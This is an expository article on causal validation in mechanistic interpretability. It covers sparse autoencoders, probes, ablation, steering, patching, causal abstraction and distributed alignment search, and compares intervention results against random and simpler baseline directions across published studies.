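# Causal validation of interpretability features: testing whether recovered directions affect model behaviour in ways other decompositions miss

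## Features, decompositions and interventions

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers whose meanings nobody designed. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers represent. Many of its methods split the numbers into directions, called features, and attach a meaning to each, such as positive sentiment or legal terms. To call a direction a feature is to claim that it varies with the concept and that the network uses it to produce its output. Correlations can support the first claim, but the second needs an experiment, called causal validation, in which researchers change the activity along the direction, let the network run on, and measure the effect on the output.

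### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position a transformer holds one vector of numbers, its activation there. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and thousands in large ones. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It has two parts, an attention module that brings in information from other positions and a feed-forward block called the MLP, and each part computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

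$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention update. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts the sum into one score per token in its vocabulary, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Every later layer works from the same sum, so an experimenter can edit it at one layer and watch the consequences at the output.

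No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so we have little reason to expect each coordinate to represent one concept. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed unit vector $d$, and the projection $d \cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions, including concepts that occupy curved surfaces in activation space.

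How many such directions can there be? A space with $n$ coordinates has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If most concepts are absent from most text, a network can give each one a nearly perpendicular direction and put up with slight interference when two of them turn up together. This is the superposition hypothesis. Under it, an activation is a sparse sum

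$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n$$

in which nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. It would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It is still a hypothesis, though: Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise without superposition, and that dictionary methods can turn up interpretable features even where there is none.

### Where the directions come from

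Two common methods for finding a direction, the difference of means and the linear probe, need labelled examples. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used both on short film reviews that differed in their adjectives. The difference of means is the average activation over positive reviews minus the average over negative ones. A linear probe is a classifier, here logistic regression, that learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$ predicts the label from the activation $h$. The probe's direction is $w$ scaled to length one.

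Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It subtracts the mean and finds the direction along which activations vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to those already found. Independent component analysis (ICA) also subtracts the mean, but it then rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance and rotates to the axes along which the data look least Gaussian. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) reason that a direction that responds to a few particular contexts should look less Gaussian than a random one.

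Both methods return at most $n$ directions, which is too few if superposition holds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn many more. Its encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the activity of one latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are active:

$$\hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

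The columns $d_i$ of the decoder matrix are the learned directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, which penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the activations $z_i$, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second penalty. SAEs usually keep the columns at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and enlarging every column to compensate, without making the activations sparser.

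An SAE latent has two directions, one in the encoder that determines when it fires and one in the decoder that it adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced the two to be identical, but many later SAEs let them differ. Liu and Han draw the same distinction for ICA, with one map for reading component scores from an activation and another for writing components back into it. The distinction matters for interventions because they write to activations. A probe's weights are a reading direction, so anyone who adds them to an activation assumes they also work as a writing direction.

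The methods mostly agree on an easy concept such as sentiment. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Tigges and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the sentiment directions found by the probe and by difference of means (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). The first principal component had a similarity of 0.90 with the probe's direction, compared with 0.005 for a random direction.

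### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a feature's contribution:

$$h' = h - a\,d$$

For a plain direction, $a$ is the projection $d \cdot h$, so the subtraction removes the activation's entire component along $d$. For an SAE latent, $a$ is the latent's activity $z_i$, which usually differs from the projection $d_i \cdot h$ because the decoder directions of other latents overlap with $d_i$. Subtracting it therefore leaves part of the activation along $d_i$. Some experimenters set the activity to its dataset average instead of zero, because zero may itself be an unusual value.

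Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,d$$

The experimenter picks $\alpha$. With an SAE, experimenters also commonly hold a latent at a chosen value $c$, which amounts to $h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i$. The result can fall outside the range of activations that real text produces. Tigges and colleagues steered a glowing film review towards increasingly negative completions this way, but were wary of the method for this reason.

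Patching takes the size of the change from the network itself. Run the network on inputs A and B, record the projections $p_A = d \cdot h_A$ and $p_B = d \cdot h_B$, and give B the value from A:

$$h'_B = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,d$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with landmarks. Input A is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and input B is "The Colosseum is in". If the patch makes the model continue B with "Paris", the patched activity matters for recalling the location. A one-direction patch has an effect only if the inputs differ along $d$ (otherwise the bracket is zero) and the later layers respond to changes along $d$. Cunningham and colleagues patched sets of SAE latents with the same formula, summed over the chosen latents.

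Three readouts cover most experiments. The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival, and it registers small shifts even when the model's answer stays the same. The flip rate is the share of inputs on which the answer changes. KL divergence compares whole distributions over the next token,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

and equals zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Its meaning depends on the comparison. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's predictions before and after an ablation, a small value means little disturbance. Cunningham and colleagues compared the patched run with a run on the target sentence, so for them a small value meant success.

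The choice of readout and test data can change how strong an effect looks. Tigges and colleagues patched the difference-of-means direction in Pythia-1.4b at the best layer they found. On toy reviews, this shifted the logit difference by 74% and flipped 82% of answers. On real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the same kind of patch shifted the logit difference by 28% and flipped 17% of answers. Patching a random direction had almost no effect in either setting.

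### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe with high accuracy shows that information is present in the activation, but later layers may not use it. The residual stream can carry information left over from earlier processing. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues gave an early demonstration of causal validation using BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They studied six grammatical properties that linear probes can decode from BERT's representations. For each property, they trained a linear classifier, projected out the directions it relied on, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until no classifier did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the remaining representation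 to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
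| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe easily finds phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, yet removing them does not hurt word prediction at all. This does not prove that BERT never uses them. Elazar and colleagues intervened just before the final prediction, and they suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the boundaries. More generally, Barez and colleagues caution that an output may stay unchanged because the model relies on a redundant copy of the information.

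The large drops at the top of the table deserve more suspicion. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. In their rerun, the original removal procedure did less damage than its random control for dependency labels and fine part of speech, which leaves no evidence that BERT uses either property. They then tried two more precise methods: mean projection, which removes one direction per class, computed from class averages, and LEACE, which provably erases all linear information about the label. Both removed coarse part of speech with 12 directions instead of 240. Word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.9% with mean projection and 90.2% with LEACE,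 compared with 73.0% under the original procedure. Removing 12 random directions left accuracy at about 94%. So BERT does seem to use part of speech, but much of the original drop came from removing other information.

The same gap appears in newer models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used an SAE to break its direction into latents. They ranked the latents by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" logits was to each one. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 10.5% of answers on average over five runs, compared with 5.9% for an equal number that ranked high on probe alignment alone and 1.0% for random latents. Ablating a larger set of 54 latents from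 both lists flipped 27%. The comparison somewhat favours latents on both lists, because the sensitivity ranking uses gradients of the same logit gap whose sign determines the answer. The results still show that a latent's alignment with a good probe is a poor guide to its effect on the model's answers.

Ablation can flip a model's answers without making the model more accurate. In one test with 800 statements, ablating 16 latents from both lists flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve.

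The gap between decoding and control depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that two Llama models scored relatively well both on decoding category relations and on controlling word predictions through the decoded directions. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked reasonably well, but the directions had only weak control over word predictions.

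### One activation, two decompositions

Even a perfect description of an activation can leave open whether the directions it identifies affect the model's behaviour. Suppose a residual stream has just two coordinates, and $h = (4, 4)$ on some input. If the later layers compute the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" as $L = h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}h_2$, then $L = 2$ and the model answers "Yes".

Decomposition P has the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Decomposition Q has $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each rebuilds the activation exactly:

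$$\text{P:}\quad (4,4) = 4\,(1,0) + 4\,(0,1)$$
$$\text{Q:}\quad (4,4) = 1\,(1,0) + 5\,(0.6,0.8)$$

P and Q would reconstruct every other point in the plane equally well too, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. But ablating their shared direction, $(1, 0)$, has different effects. Under P its activity is 4, so the ablation leaves $(0, 4)$, and $L$ drops to $-2$, which flips the answer to "No". Under Q its activity is 1, so the ablation leaves $(3, 4)$, where $L$ is 1 and the answer stays "Yes".

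Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but which one describes the network depends on how the activation was produced. If one earlier component wrote 1 unit along $(1, 0)$ and another wrote 5 units along $(0.6, 0.8)$, then silencing the first would produce $(3, 4)$, and Q's prediction is correct. If they instead wrote 4 units each, one along each axis, P's prediction is correct. The vector is $(4, 4)$ in both cases, so telling them apart takes more data, such as how the coefficients vary over many inputs or what happens when someone changes the input.

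PCA, ICA and SAEs each choose axes by making an extra assumption, that variance, non-Gaussianity or sparsity, respectively, picks out the right ones. The assumption can fail even when the fit looks good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as happens in practice, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all from among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%.

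Researchers therefore turn to interventions, but they disagree about what an intervention has to show. One standard requires only that changing the activity along a direction changes behaviour in the expected way, as Tigges and colleagues showed for sentiment. A stricter standard requires the direction to do more than random directions and simpler methods can. This standard motivates the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues use as baselines. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect must come from a computation the network performs without intervention, because a patch can also change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway.

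## The view that a successful intervention shows a feature's causal role

The standard that Tigges and colleagues met for sentiment is the least demanding of the three, but its defenders think it is sufficient. They start from the interventionist account of causation, on which a variable causes an outcome if changing the variable changes the outcome. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt this account in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, following the philosopher James Woodward. On this view, explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened had things been different, and gaining some control over it. An outcome can have several causes in this sense. For example, a thermostat controls a room's temperature even though opening a window would also change it.

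Suppose someone claims that a direction represents the country a city is in. The claim can be tested by running the model on a prompt about Paris and replacing the value along this direction with the value from a run on Tokyo. If the claim is right, the model should then place Paris in Japan. The same kind of swap should work for other pairs of cities, including cities not used to find the direction. The claim could fail on any of these pairs, and a direction with no effect on later layers would fail on nearly all of them. If the predictions keep coming true, it is hard to see what more "the network uses this direction to represent the country" could mean.

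### Causal abstraction and its score

This argument depends on a hypothesis precise enough to predict the result of every intervention. In causal abstraction, the hypothesis is a small causal model, with variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. Researchers call it the high-level model and treat the network as the low-level one. An alignment between the two assigns each high-level variable a part of the network, such as a group of neurons or a subspace, and a function $\tau$ that translates the activity there into a value of the variable.

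Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call the high-level model $H$ an abstraction of the network $L$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets a part $I$ of the network to a value $i$,

$$\tau(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the high-level model. The two results must match.

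Trained networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers measure how often it holds. They take a base input $B$, patch in activity from a source input $A$, and make the corresponding swap in the high-level model. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two answers agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(B,A)} \mathbf{1}\big[\tau(L_{\text{patched from }A}(B)) = H_{\text{patched from }A}(B)\big]$$

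IIA can separate hypotheses that ordinary accuracy cannot. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, whether a given price fell within a given range. They wrote four high-level models that all solve the task perfectly. One checks the price against the lower bound as an intermediate step, another checks it against both bounds, a third computes the midpoint of the range, and the fourth stores the range as a single unit. Both boundary-checking models reached an IIA at or above Alpaca's own accuracy of 85%. The midpoint and single-unit models peaked at around 72%, not far above the roughly 60% that a random rotation of the activations achieved. These results are evidence against the midpoint and single-unit models as explanations of how Alpaca solves the task.

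*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes patching, concept erasure, SAEs and steering in the same terms, so the framework isn't tied to one way of finding features.

### Distributed alignment search

Early applications tried out groups of neurons by brute force, which misses any variable that the network spreads across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace instead, by optimising for the intervention result that the hypothesis predicts:

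1. Choose a layer and token position, and a matrix $Q$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors. These columns span the candidate subspace.
2. Run the network on a base $B$ and a source $A$, and record the activations $h_B$ and $h_A$.
3. Replace the base's component in the subspace with the source's, and let the network run on: $h'_B = h_B + QQ^\top(h_A - h_B)$. With one column, this is the one-direction patch.
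4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. Its answer, $y^*$, is the counterfactual label.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss $-\log P(y^* \mid h'_B)$ and adjust $Q$ by gradient descent to lower it. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and its two hidden units mix them by a 20° rotation:

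$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network answers "true" when $O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. The high-level model stores $V_1 = x_1$ and $V_2 = x_2$ and answers $V_1 \wedge V_2$, which is true only when both are 1.

With base $(0,1)$ and source $(1,1)$, copying $V_1$ from the source gives $1 \wedge 1$, so the counterfactual label is "true". The hidden activations are $h_B = (-0.34, 0.94)$ for the base and $h_A = (0.60, 1.28)$ for the source. If we guess that $V_1$ is stored in the first hidden unit and copy that unit from the source, we get $(0.60, 0.94)$ and $O = -0.26$. The guess fails because the network outputs "false", which doesn't match the counterfactual label.

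Now try the direction $d = (0.94, 0.34)$, which lies 20° from the first unit's axis. The base's projection on it is 0 and the source's is 1, so the patch gives

$$h'_B = (-0.34, 0.94) + 1 \cdot (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28)$$

Here $O = 0.08$ and the answer is "true", as predicted. If the network converted $O$ into a probability with the logistic function, the loss on this pair would be 0.83 for the neuron swap and 0.65 for the direction swap. Differences like this move gradient descent away from the neuron's axis.

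DAS also worked on a network trained to judge whether the objects in two pairs are equal in both or unequal in both. The natural algorithm computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. DAS found subspaces in the first layer with an IIA of 100% for this algorithm, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. An alternative algorithm that only stores the first object never exceeded 55%, where chance is about 50%. These scores were measured on the data used to train the alignment, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, although the alternative had the same advantage and still failed.

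### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

An edit can also succeed by changing too much. If an experimenter copies the entire Tokyo activation into a run on Paris, the model may well place Paris in Japan, but it may also say that Parisians speak Japanese. Such an edit does not isolate a feature for country. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this problem. It covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with at least 500 entities and four attributes.

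To test a feature for attribute $A$, they patch its value from another entity $E'$ into prompts about entity $E$. They then compute two scores:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr[\text{answer about } A \text{ becomes } A_{E'}]$$
$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \operatorname*{mean}_{A^* \neq A} \Pr[\text{answer about } A^* \text{ stays } A^*_E]$$

If $A$ is the country, a patch from Tokyo into Paris should change France to Japan (Cause) but leave French as the language (Iso). The combined score is

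$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\big]$$

Huang and colleagues applied several methods to the residual stream of Llama2-7B at the last token of the entity's name. They tested each on unfamiliar entities and, separately, on unfamiliar prompt wordings. DAS trains only for Cause, while their multi-task version, MDAS, adds a loss term for Iso.

| Method | New entities | New prompt wordings |
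|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on Cause and, if the model answered the original prompts correctly, 1 on Iso. Its average would be 50%, higher than whole-state patching, PCA or the SAE achieved, so it makes sense to read Cause and Iso separately before concluding much from the ranking. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues chose its latents by whether a classifier could predict the attribute from them, while DAS and MDAS were trained directly on interventions.

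Even MDAS could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods in the study struggled with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model or the task rather than in a particular method. The difficulty may not be a fault, since an intervention that makes the model place Paris in Japan could reasonably also change the language it gives for Paris to Japanese.

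### Clamping latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known use of this standard for SAE features is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). The researchers trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. They interpreted latents by looking at the text that activated them. They then clamped individual latents, holding each at a chosen value at every token position, and checked whether the output fitted the interpretation. They expressed each value as a multiple of the latent's maximum activation over the SAE's training data.

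When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Their experiments with code are more informative because code allows sharper predictions. One latent fires on bugs in several programming languages but not on typing errors in English prose. Clamping it to 3 times its maximum on a correct program made Claude predict an error message. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum on a faulty program made Claude predict the output the program would have produced without the bug. Another latent fires on functions that perform addition. Clamping it to 5 times its maximum made Claude answer that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and describe the function as computing a sum.

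An interventionist would count this as good evidence. The interpretations were based on text where the latents were active, but the experimenters turned the latents up on prompts where they were inactive. Each interpretation therefore gave a prediction about a new situation, and that prediction was correct.

But Templeton and colleagues found that clamping typically had interesting effects only at values outside the range they had observed, and that extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, produced nonsense. They suspect that real text activates several related latents together, whereas clamping changes only one. Interchange interventions are less prone to unnatural values because they use values from real runs.

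Templeton and colleagues' ablations stayed closer to the model's normal operation. They had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set each active latent to zero in turn. Zeroing the latents for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers had the biggest effects on Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". When the sentence asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, which is the kind of selectivity that RAVEL measures. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked.

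They made one comparison with a simpler method. For each of seven latents that had already steered Claude successfully, they built a difference-of-means vector from one or two examples with the concept and a similar number without it, and tuned its strength by hand. The vectors worked about as well as the latents for gender bias and agreement, but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

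This comparison favours the SAE because it includes only latents that had already worked and gives the other method very few examples. Templeton and colleagues accept that vectors built from more data might do as well or better, but leave a rigorous comparison to later work, which steering benchmarks have since taken up. They also do not report clamping random directions at matching strength, so the experiments do not show how much of the effect depends on the SAE's particular direction.

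### Which rivals would have passed

In the two-unit network, a range of directions can get a perfect score. The network has four possible inputs, which give 16 combinations of base and source. The direction that carries $x_1$ lies at 20°, but every direction between 14° and 23° also gives the predicted answer on all 16, because the answer depends only on whether $O$ is positive. These directions are so close to the correct one that confusing them does little harm. But when an activation has thousands of coordinates, the directions that pass can differ much more, and some may act through normally dormant pathways. A search that optimises for the effect may also inflate it.

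A single SAE can contain several latents related to the same concept. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latents in the largest SAE include one for the bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the names of other bridges and one for famous landmarks. Clamping one of the other latents might also have made Claude talk about bridges. Without that experiment, the clamp supports the claim that the chosen latent influences whether Claude talks about the bridge, but not that it does so more effectively than the others.

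A successful test can also leave a feature's label in doubt. In their second DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for a variable recording whether one word implies the other. But a further search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that store the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace therefore represented the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation, rather than the relation itself.

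Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that a direction trained on a single pair of facts may only implement the rule "return the source's answer", and they suspect that many directions could do that. To rule out such directions, they want training on many examples and testing on separate ones. They add that a perfect score shows only that the high-level model is faithful under the interventions the experimenters performed.

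The result of an intervention test depends on how flexible the alignment is, and more test data does not remove this dependence. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the alignment may be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, using a task in which the model must name the person who receives an object. The general proof does not cover alignments restricted to linear maps, as in DAS, but Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could still raise IIA on an untrained network once its hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than its input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which Sutter and colleagues cite, showed that many algorithms can align with the same network.

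Defenders of the view can accept much of this, since interventionism does not require a cause to be unique. A direction that passes the intervention test on new inputs does influence the behaviour, even if other directions would pass too. But passing the test is not by itself a reason to prefer an SAE latent to another direction that also passes and is easier to obtain.

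## The view that a feature must do more than random and simpler directions

The comparative view holds that an effect is evidence for a decomposition only if directions from other sources do not produce it. This comparison is needed because later layers compute something from whatever vector they receive, so almost any large enough change to an activation changes the output. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated real activations towards random points. The model's predictions barely changed up to about 40°, but the KL divergence rose beyond that.

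A random push can look meaningful. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering the language model OLMo towards and away from a category of events labelled "social". At the highest steering strength, one random direction lowered the share of outputs in that category by 7.8 percentage points. If a researcher had labelled that direction "solitude", the drop would have seemed to support the label. The probe's direction raised the share by 33.9 points relative to the random push, and lowered it by 24.9 when reversed. Telling the two cases apart requires this comparison, but one random direction is a small sample.

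How strongly a passed test suggests that a direction is a feature depends on which directions the experimenter compares it with. Suppose 90% of true features would pass the test. If half of all comparison directions also pass, then a pass multiplies the odds that the tested direction is a feature by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If only 1% of them pass, it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.01 = 90.

### Why uniform random vectors are a weak baseline

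The simplest comparison is a vector with a uniformly random direction. The experimenter draws each coordinate independently from a normal distribution and scales the vector to the same length as the push being tested. With thousands of coordinates, such a vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, so it almost always misses the few directions that matter for a behaviour.

Uniform random vectors don't reflect how activations vary. Suppose an activation has 1,000 coordinates, with a variance of 100 along ten perpendicular directions and 1 along the other 990. A uniform random vector has on average 1% of its squared length in the ten high-variance directions. A random vector with the covariance of the activations has about half (1,000 out of 1,990), so at equal length it typically moves the activation about seven times as far along them. Later layers learned from activations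 that vary most along these directions, so they plausibly respond mostly to changes there. SAE training also favours these directions because it penalises reconstruction error. A latent could therefore have a larger effect than uniform random vectors without representing anything in particular.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small on about 2 million tokens. Covariance-matched random directions changed the model's predictions more than uniform random ones did. SAE decoder directions also changed them more than uniform ones in every case, but whether they had more effect than covariance-matched ones depended on the SAE's type and sparsity. Directions from end-to-end SAEs had no more effect than those from ordinary SAEs, even though end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output.

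Lee and Heimersheim also corrected an earlier comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a covariance-matched random point. Both pushes partly subtract the original activation, and that subtraction itself has a large effect. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction, the advantage over covariance-matched directions nearly disappeared. Heimersheim has since noted in the original report that he is less confident in the result.

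Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters for steering. They took a difference-of-means direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and compared its effect on a logit difference with the effects of 320 directions of each of three kinds, all scaled to disturb unrelated text about equally. The tested direction had an effect of 4.23. The 95th percentile was 2.35 for uniform random directions, 3.84 for random directions within the top eight principal components, and 4.12 for directions built from the same prompt pairs with the sign of each pair flipped at random before averaging. The tested direction therefore exceeded the 95th percentile for all three kinds, but only narrowly for the last two.

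In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), difference-of-means steering had a mean gain of 0.124, while three kinds of control, including directions from shuffled labels, averaged close to zero. But shuffled directions should point away from the tested direction about as often as towards it, so their average could be close to zero even if some had large gains. Comparing the tested direction with the upper tail of the control gains is therefore more informative than comparing it with their mean.

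### What each comparison rules out

The table lists the main comparison directions, roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Comparison directions | How to get them | What beating them rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random vectors | Draw every coordinate independently | Any push of this length would do |
| Covariance-matched random vectors | Draw from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations | Any push along high-variance directions would do |
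| Differences between unrelated activations | Run two unrelated prompts and subtract | Any change from one real state towards another would do |
| Dictionary from an untrained network | Train the same SAE on the same architecture with random weights | The text and the architecture suffice, without anything the network learned |
| PCA and ICA components | Find the axes of greatest variance or least Gaussian shape | A cheaper unsupervised method would do |
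| Difference of means | Subtract average activations for two sets of labelled examples | A few labels and a subtraction would do |
| Supervised directions | Train a probe on labels, or DAS on intervention results | Optimising directly for the concept or the effect would do better |

If a latent fails to beat a baseline in the table, the implication depends on the baseline. If the latent does no better than covariance-matched noise, its effect is little evidence that the SAE found anything. If it does no better than a difference of means, it may well be a real feature, but the experimenter did not need an SAE to find it. Supervised directions are trained on the concept or the effect itself, so they are more useful as an estimate of what is achievable than as a standard every latent must meet. All of these comparisons also require interventions of equal strength, which is hard to define.

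Another common control uses random latents from the same SAE, which tests the choice of latents but not the dictionary. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used this control in two models that operate robots. In OpenVLA, latents whose activity changed at key moments of a task had the strongest effects. In the part of π0.5 that generates movements, editing the top latents from nearly any ranking made the robot fail, so failure there is poor evidence for any particular account of what a latent represents.

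### The founding comparisons

The early causal tests of SAEs used baselines from the middle of this range. Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with principal components on indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads that Alice and Bob went to a store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and should predict "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with a different name, such as Vanessa, and patched features from that run into the original at layer 11. For each decomposition, a search algorithm used 50 examples to order the features so that each further patch usually brought the predictions closer to those for the new name. SAE features reached a given KL divergence with fewer patches and smaller edits than principal components did.

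A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity and not just from training an autoencoder. But the sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, and even many patches with them left the model's predictions further from the target. Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs with random directions and ICA only on interpretability scores, where ICA did about as well as the SAE in layer 4 of Pythia-70M. The patching results therefore don't show whether ICA would have done as well as the SAE.

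Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared SAE latents with neurons. They wanted the smallest circuit, meaning a subset of a network's units, that could account for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. For four sentence structures, they estimated every unit's effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs, kept the units with the largest effects and set all others to their averages. They scored a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

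$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures the preference for one verb form over the other, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. Fewer than 100 SAE nodes explained most of the performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few nodes from the SAE circuit was enough to eliminate the model's performance on the task, compared with hundreds of neurons.

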